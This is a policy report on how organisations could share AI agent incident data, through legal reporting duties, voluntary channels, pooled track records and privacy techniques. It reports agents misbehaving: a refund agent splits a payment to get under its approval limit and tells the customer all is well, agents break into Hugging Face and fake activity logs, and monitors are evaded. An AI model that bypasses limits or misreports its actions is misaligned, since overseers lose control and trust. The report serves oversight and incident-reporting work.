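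This removes the need for strangers to read the shop's data, but software still reads all of it, and European law also counts automated analysis of personal data as processing. It also leaves the last steps of detection to the customer. A bank with a large security team may respond well, but a small shop may leave many alerts unread, and the provider may never learn that it did.

Alerts go to the customer, which is a problem when the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI partly solves this by also receiving the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to restrict the customer's access. But it cannot see the content, so it may also restrict a legitimate security researcher. A customer who thinks this has happened can release the relevant sessions and appeal.

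Sessions released in this way can explain a particular failure, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents fail. Suppose a monitor flags 100 sessions, 40 of which contain real misbehaviour. If customers release 80% of the false alarms but only 20% of the real cases, which are more embarrassing, the provider receives 48 false alarms and 8 real cases. It would conclude that 14% of flags were justified, when the true figure was 40%. A contract could instead require the customer to release a random sample of flagged sessions with personal details removed, or have an independent reviewer read the sample on the customer's premises and report only the counts.

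The shop can also test the monitoring without exposing anyone. It can run synthetic attacks involving invented customers through the monitoring system and send the provider only the detection rate.

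## What stops organisations sharing what they observe?

Suppose the online shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $100, and the payment system rejects anything larger unless an employee approves it. A buyer returns a $240 coat. When the payment system rejects the $240 refund, the agent pays her $100, $100 and $40 instead and tells her the refund is complete. She was entitled to the money, so nobody has lost anything. An employee notices the three payments only by chance a week later.

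This failure matters beyond the shop, because any organisation that relies on a limit per payment may have the same weakness.

### Who could use a report

| Recipient | What it would need to know | What the report could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The transcript, the model version, and the agent's tools and instructions | The buyer's order and the shop's refund rules |
| Other customers | That this version splits payments to get under a limit, and that a daily limit per buyer stops it | A weakness that dishonest buyers could exploit |
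| Rival developers | The kind of task, and any training that may have encouraged the behaviour | How the developer trains its models |
| A regulator | How often it happened, what harm it did and what the developer changed | Possible evidence of a breach of the law |
| The public | Whether agents of this kind get round limits, and whether anyone has fixed the fault | The names of the companies, if readers can guess them |

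The developer needs the most revealing account of what an organisation observed. Other customers need only a warning of a sentence or two, with no transcript or personal data, so many of the obstacles to sharing a full record don't apply.

### What contracts and the law forbid

Confidentiality clauses can legally bar the shop from sharing what it learns about a supplier's product, and the developer from sharing what it learns about the shop, unless the other party waives them. The shop may publish its own fraud checks if it is willing to lose trade-secret protection for them, so whether it does is a matter of incentive, but a developer that has those checks in a transcript usually has no right to publish them.

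European data protection law also restricts the sharing of personal data. The shop needs a legal ground for giving the buyer's details to anyone else, and its purpose must be compatible with the one for which it collected them. The law does not cover truly anonymous information, but a transcript without names can still identify people.

Competition law stops rivals from exchanging information that would help them coordinate, such as prices or launch plans. A description of the split refund contains no such information, although a fuller report might include sales volumes or the date of the next release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, has set up legal arrangements to keep its members' exchanges within competition law. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what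 they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. The brief also warns that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine sharing. A cautious lawyer may therefore block a report that the law allows.

### What companies would rather not disclose

The law seldom forbids publishing the trick, but doing so would show dishonest buyers how to get past the limit. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and publish once a fix is available. But a model's developer may have no quick fix, and rival models may have the same flaw.

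Legal and reputational risks also discourage sharing, though they don't prohibit it. A written report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a developer that searches hard for failures and publishes them can look worse than one that never searches. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. These fears are reasonable. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

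Victims have less reason than developers to keep quiet. KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in, disclosed it days before OpenAI did. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would have produced no report at that point, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

Developers also can't report what they never see. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that run agents built on open-weight models. The memo cites a University of Toronto demonstration of a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The worm was powered by publicly available models running on local machines, so no developer would have had a log of it.

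### Reporting duties in December 2026

None of the main AI incident laws would require anyone to report the split refund. They apply to the companies that supply models or high-risk systems, and the incidents they cover are mostly serious harms.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Start date of August 2, 2026, but current reach uncertain | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
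| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority for the 24-hour report |
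| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

As of September, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local, but California and New York have prepared for one. California's emergency office can accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and Davis Polk notes that New York State's office can do the same.

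### The European rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. Under the Act's timetable, this duty began in August 2026, but the EU has given companies longer to meet other requirements for high-risk systems. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the date from which certain users must assess effects on fundamental rights. It is therefore uncertain how many providers Article 73 already binds in practice.

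DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not meet this definition, and nor does a pattern of small errors unless its effects reach one of these levels.

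The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

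The European rules are better suited than California's to agents that break into other companies' systems, because they have a category for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Uuk reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. These questions suggest that the first reports left out a good deal. The Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive, and GovAI points out that the European rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with one another.

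Other laws can apply regardless of what caused the harm. If the shop's agent had leaked buyers' addresses, European data protection law would normally have required the shop to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

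- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can cover a near miss. The second requires a disaster, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If agents in 10,000 shops each overpaid by $100, the total loss would be $1 million, which is a thousandth of the damage threshold and would not come from a single incident.

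The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". Agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but deception qualifies only when it comes with a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how to judge that. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, the threshold was too high, because it excluded the year's most informative incident.

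Reports to California are confidential. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests but lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Even lawmakers may receive copies with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also file reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers. The shop could report its split refund there, but the event would not meet the legal definition of an incident.

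New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the contents of a report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. But according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred. A developer that took 60 days to reach that conclusion could still report on time on day 63. California's 15 days start on discovery, which has a similar weakness when a company finds its own incident months late, as Anthropic did.

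The states have also tried to make reporting less risky. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that a company reporting in New York can distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

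### Should near misses be reportable?

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, because broad duties could give regulators more reports than they can handle and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules.

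The worry about the volume of reports is still justified. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions in one public collection. At that rate, a duty to report every case would produce 19,000 reports per million sessions, most of them about disabled tests and unreviewed code.

But the events of 2026 are a reason not to make all reporting of near misses voluntary. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff learned of the agents' message board and of the agents' administrator access to an internal system. Under the forum's approach, OpenAI would not have had to tell a regulator about either, though both were useful warnings.

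A narrower trigger could cover such warnings without covering every disabled test. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed trigger as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would include some failed attacks. This wording seems a sensible minimum, although it would miss a message board that had so far affected only the developer. It would also miss the split refund, which is better suited to a voluntary channel.

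California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations published in November, which include wider incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law.

### Voluntary channels

The best-established channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. Its brief names six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

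- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop test datasets for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The forum says this sharing has led to concrete improvements, but it has published no counts or individual cases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members share, whether some contribute much less than others, or whether OpenAI told anyone about the message board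 before the July attack.

The shop cannot use this channel directly. Its developer could report the split refund as a weakness, but the agreement focuses on the most serious risks, and the shop might never learn whether anyone acted on it. The forum plans to include other frontier developers, but that would not give ordinary customers access.

OpenAI now plans to publish cases of concerning behaviour regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), though it still chooses which cases to publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Whether the body will handle incident reports is unknown.

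The proposal most useful to the shop came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, in October. He told a meeting of national leaders that users of AI also encounter serious failures and near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes his plan for interested countries to agree on incident categories, then test a secure way to exchange reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that expert talks are to follow, with no timetable.

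### What aviation does differently

Wong compared his plan to aviation, where a fatal crash showed the danger of keeping a near miss private. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

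The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to circulate such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others can report unsafe events in confidence, and three features encourage them to do so.

The first is limited immunity. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the regulator may still find that a violation occurred. Deliberate acts, crimes and accidents are not protected. GovAI similarly proposes testing safe harbours for AI companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbour could spare a company a regulator's fine, but it would not stop customers from leaving, and it would prevent private lawsuits only if the law provided for that. It should exclude companies that conceal what they know.

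Aviation's use of a neutral recipient for reports would be easier to copy. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. In California, by contrast, the emergency office that receives incident reports can pass them to other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. An independent body with technical staff and no enforcement role could receive reports from both developers and customers.

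NASA also removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. Doing the same for reports about AI agents would protect the shop better than the developer. Thousands of shops use similar agents, but only a few companies make the leading models. Other customers also need to know which model version split the payments, just as aviation reports name the type of aircraft. A developer would have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

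A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it and can explain what went wrong, but an agent's account of its own errors may be unreliable. The shop's agent told the buyer that all was well, and an employee found the split refund by chance. Matias and Zhang argue that training by trial and reward can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. An incident report about an agent therefore needs the original log as supporting evidence, even if only the neutral body may read the log.

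### Why counting reports does not give a failure rate

The number of voluntary reports depends on how people use an agent and how willing they are to report, as well as on how often it fails:

reports = sessions × failure probability × share of failures that someone notices and reports

In this invented comparison, the worse agent receives fewer reports:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
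| Failure probability | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share noticed and reported | 2% | 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 5 |

Agent A receives four times as many reports as agent B, although B fails five times as often. If the reporting body knew how many sessions each agent had run, it could calculate reports per session and would correctly rank B as worse. But its estimated failure rates would be 0.002% for A and 0.005% for B, which are 50 and 100 times too low. If a news story persuaded A's users to report 10% of failures instead of 2%, A's reports would rise from 20 to 100 with no change in the agent.

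Twenty accurate reports of separate failures show that at least 20 failures happened, and a single report can be enough to act on. For example, another shop that reads about an agent splitting a refund into smaller payments can add a daily limit per buyer the same day, without knowing how often agents do this.

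## Would a shared track record make agents easier to trust?

A pooled record, which combines observations from several organisations, lets them find out much sooner how often an agent fails. Suppose ten organisations have each watched the same agent complete 300 runs without a failure. By the zero-failure bound of roughly 3/*N*, each can rule out failure probabilities above about 1%. Together they have 3,000 clean runs and can rule out probabilities above about 0.1%. The online shop would need 18 months to collect that many runs alone.

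This tenfold gain requires all ten to run the same agent under the same conditions, count the same events as failures and report whatever they saw.

### When organisations with failures stay silent

If an agent fails in 1% of runs and 200 organisations each run it 300 times, about ten of them will see no failures, by luck. If only those ten report their results, the pooled record will contain 3,000 clean runs and appear to rule out failure rates above 0.1%, although the true rate is ten times higher. With enough organisations, selective reporting can produce a clean pooled record at almost any failure rate.

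Sometimes the other party to a transaction discourages negative feedback. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, report that eBay users hesitated to leave it because they feared getting some in return. After a mix-up, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to post a negative comment.

A pool can protect itself by enrolling its members before their first run and counting silence as failure. If the failure probability is *p*, one organisation has a clean record with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The pool's operator finds the values of *q* that are too low to explain the number of clean reports, then converts them into values of *p*:

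| Clean reports from ten enrolled organisations | Failure probability ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 0.10% |
| 9 | Above 0.17% |
| 8 | Above 0.24% |
| 5 | Above 0.50% |

With eight clean reports, an operator who simply ignored the two silent members would have claimed a bound of 0.12%, half the correct figure.

Enrolling in a shared track record cannot reveal failures that the members missed. If each member's monitoring finds 25.2% of failures, as the shop's does, 3,000 runs without a reported failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 0.4%.

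### When the average describes nobody

Nine organisations might use the agent to fix bugs, where it fails in 0.01% of runs, while the tenth uses it to migrate databases, where it fails in 0.5%. There is still a 17% chance that all 3,000 runs are clean. The pooled bound of 0.1% is then correct for the average failure rate, which is about 0.06%, but that average is far below the tenth organisation's rate and well above the rate for the other nine.

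A member learns nothing about its own risk from the pool unless it has some reason to think that its use resembles the others'. The 3,000 clean runs limit the average of the ten failure rates to 0.1%, so the ten rates add up to at most 1%. One member could account for all of that 1%, which is the same bound it already had from its own 300 runs.

Members should therefore report counts for each type of task and each version of the agent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes something similar for marketplaces where agents sell software work. Each agent would have a separate reputation "card" for each context, because competence at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another.

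Members also need to agree on what counts as a failure. One shop might record the split refund as a failure because the agent bypassed a limit, while another might record it as a success because the buyer received the right amount.

### Which runs belong to the same agent?

An agent can keep its name and memory while its behaviour changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a lasting agent by its identity, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treat the language model as a replaceable part. They moved a working agent from Codex to Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and task history. Its user may reasonably think of it as the same assistant, but Zhao and Zhao do not claim that it behaves the same after the move. A pool should therefore not combine its runs from before and after the move.

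Copying an agent makes it harder to identify, because two copies on two servers start with the same identifier even though their memories soon differ. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each copy a new identifier with a link to its parent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session, an ID with information attached, including incidents. These incidents could concern that session alone, one user, one dated version or every version of the system. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. A pooled failure rate is most useful when it covers one dated version, because a single session provides too little evidence and a history of all versions mixes different agents together.

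Proposed standards do not always require this information. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), which would extend a common login standard, requires the provider and the instance to be recorded but only recommends recording the version. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also record the agent's tools and the limits of its authority, because what an agent can do depends on more than its model's weights. Pools need to record both the tools and the limits, because an agent that can only propose refunds carries different risks from one that can pay them.

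### Shedding a bad reputation

If a new name is free, an agent's owner can abandon a bad record and start again. Friedman and Resnick study this with a game in which players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

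With permanent names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and cheating does not pay. With free new names, a player can cheat, collect 2 and return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players often cheat them while they have to cooperate. Each such meeting produces a total gain of 1 instead of 2, and most of the newcomers who pay this price have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. If a share α of players leaves and is replaced each round, the best average gain is about

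1 − α/(2 − α)

With 10% turnover, this is about 0.95, so cheap names cost the community about 5% of what it could have gained.

A patient agent also has less reason to behave well if it can easily take a new name. In the earlier example, each run with the user's trust was worth 1 to the agent, and it would lose 99 if it lost that trust for good. If it can regain the same trust under a new name after 20 runs, it loses only about 18. At the shop's detection rate, a gain of about 4.5, instead of 25, would then be enough to make misbehaving worthwhile.

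A good record can itself increase the temptation, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles payments worth *v*. Leaving aside its running costs, it earns *fv* in fees if it stays honest. If it cheats, it gains

(θ − κ)*v* − *R*

where θ is the share of the payments it can take, κ is the share it has deposited as a stake and would forfeit, and *R* is the cost of starting again. Say the fee is 5%, the agent can take 60%, a new start costs $5,000 and there is no stake. With $5,000 of payments, cheating loses $2,000 and honesty earns $250. With $100,000, cheating brings $55,000 and honesty $5,000.

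This comparison leaves out future fees, which are a reason to stay honest. A stake worth half the payments would remove the immediate gain from cheating in the $100,000 case, but Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money also makes honest work less profitable.

Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees and find that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poorer honest players. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is, using a technique called blind signatures.

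The identifier behind a shared track record would have to belong to the person or company responsible for the agent, because an owner can create any number of agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding, and suggests that an intermediary could hold the owner's details and release them only when someone needs redress. A company could still escape its record by setting up a subsidiary, but that takes more effort than choosing a new username.

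### How an open registry has performed

ERC-8004, a public registry for agents on Ethereum and other blockchains, lacks such safeguards. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent there or rate someone else's. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
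|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
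| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet. Under the same label, "review", some reviewers gave scores out of 5 and others out of 100. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and puts almost no limit on the values, so one rating of about −155,000 could reduce the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

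Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of funds. Unrelated people can share a source, such as a currency exchange, so this method may flag too many reviewers. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is a clearer problem. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that customers normally use to pay these agents. The designers of ERC-8004 expected other services to filter the ratings and assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for assessing reviewers did not yet exist.

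One proposal is to require evidence of a real transaction, use medians and limit the influence of wallets with a common funder. In *AgentValve* (2026), participants instead limit how much they will risk on one another, and creating more fake identities does not raise the limits honest participants set. These measures would make false reputations harder to build. But proof of payment shows only that a customer paid, so the shared record would still need evidence that the agent did the work properly.

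### Adding up counts without revealing them

Even honest members may not want competitors to see how often their agents fail. With secure computation, they can calculate a total without showing one another their figures. A shop with three failures could split its count into three numbers that add up to 3, such as 41, −60 and 22. It keeps one and sends one to each of two other members, who do the same with their own counts. Each of the three members then adds up the numbers it holds and publishes the sum. Together, the three sums give the total number of failures. Real systems choose the numbers so that no single one reveals anything about the count.

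MIT researchers tried a related method for cybersecurity incidents in a system called SCRAM. According to MIT News, companies contributed encrypted data they would otherwise have considered too risky to share, and each then used its own key to help decrypt only the result. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that SCRAM could only count and add, and that the analysis suffered because one firm formatted its data incorrectly.

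Encryption makes such mistakes harder to find because nobody can inspect an odd entry. It also doesn't stop a shop that saw three failures from entering zero. Software can reject an impossible entry, such as more failures than runs, but it will accept a plausible false one.

The total can also reveal individual members' counts. In a pool of two, each member can subtract its own count to learn the other's. Magrefty (2024), in *Advancing SCRAM*, showed that SCRAM's combined results revealed sensitive information about individual firms, and that existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small groups.

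### Hiding individuals with random noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one customer from a published figure. It requires that adding or removing one customer's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11.

For counts, a common method is the Laplace mechanism, one of the standard tools that *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses. It adds random noise centred on zero. If one customer can change the count by at most Δ, the noise has

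standard deviation = √2 × Δ/ε

When Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If the true count is 2,000 failures, the published figure will still be close, falling between 1,970 and 2,030 about 95% of the time. A true count of 3 can't reliably be told apart from zero, because the published figure will be negative 37% of the time, and a true count of zero will be published as 3 or more equally often.

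Noise is especially damaging to a clean record. If the ten organisations publish a noisy count of zero for their 3,000 runs, the true count might be 10 or 20. When the expected number of failures is λ, the chance of a noisy count of zero or less is

½ exp(−λ(1 − *e*^−0.1))

This falls to 5% when λ is about 24. The members can therefore rule out only failure probabilities above 0.8% (24/3,000), which is hardly better than the 1% limit each had alone. To bring the limit back to 0.1%, they would need about 24,000 runs.

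A pool can add less noise, but this weakens privacy. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is only 1.4, but one customer's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7. Repeated releases also weaken privacy. If the pool publishes a count every month for a year at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for a customer who appears in all twelve counts weakens to ε = 1.2.

This much noise protects a customer, but the shop may be more worried about protecting itself. Hiding the contribution of a shop that could report up to 100 failures would require a Δ of 100. The standard deviation of the noise would then rise to about 1,400, which would make even the count of 2,000 unreliable.

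Organisations can combine noise with other protections. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that processes data in secure hardware, so the provider sees only combined results with noise already added. *Urania* (2025) produces summaries of chatbot use with a formal differential privacy guarantee, which Clio lacks. Neither method helps if the original reports are false.

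### What is cheap to share, and what needs access to cases

Common failures are the easiest to pool because large counts remain informative after noise is added for privacy, and members do not have to reveal any transcripts. *SYNAPSE* (2026) uses noisy counts to share how often agents call each tool when the requests may contain patients' details.

Warnings about a specific version are also easy to check, because other shops can look for the split refund on a test system without having to trust the shop that reported it.

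A claim that failures are very rare requires much more trust, because other shops cannot check it with a few tests. An intermediary with access to the underlying cases could read a random sample of supposedly clean runs, measure how many failures each member misses and check that all members define failure the same way. It could also recognise that three shops have reported the same rare fault. Noise would hide a count of three, but the transcripts might show the same version making the same mistake with the same tool.

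Finding the cause of a failure also requires the details of the case. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says that an agent incident may originate with the person who started the task, a malicious tool, another agent's input or faulty communication between agents. Investigators need to know which identity the agent used for each tool call. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), which is about researchers' access to social media data, similarly finds that differential privacy is useful for aggregate questions but unsuitable for studying individual decisions.

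Members would also have to check the intermediary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. An intermediary for agent records should therefore publish how many cases it read and how often it found failures in runs that members had reported as clean.
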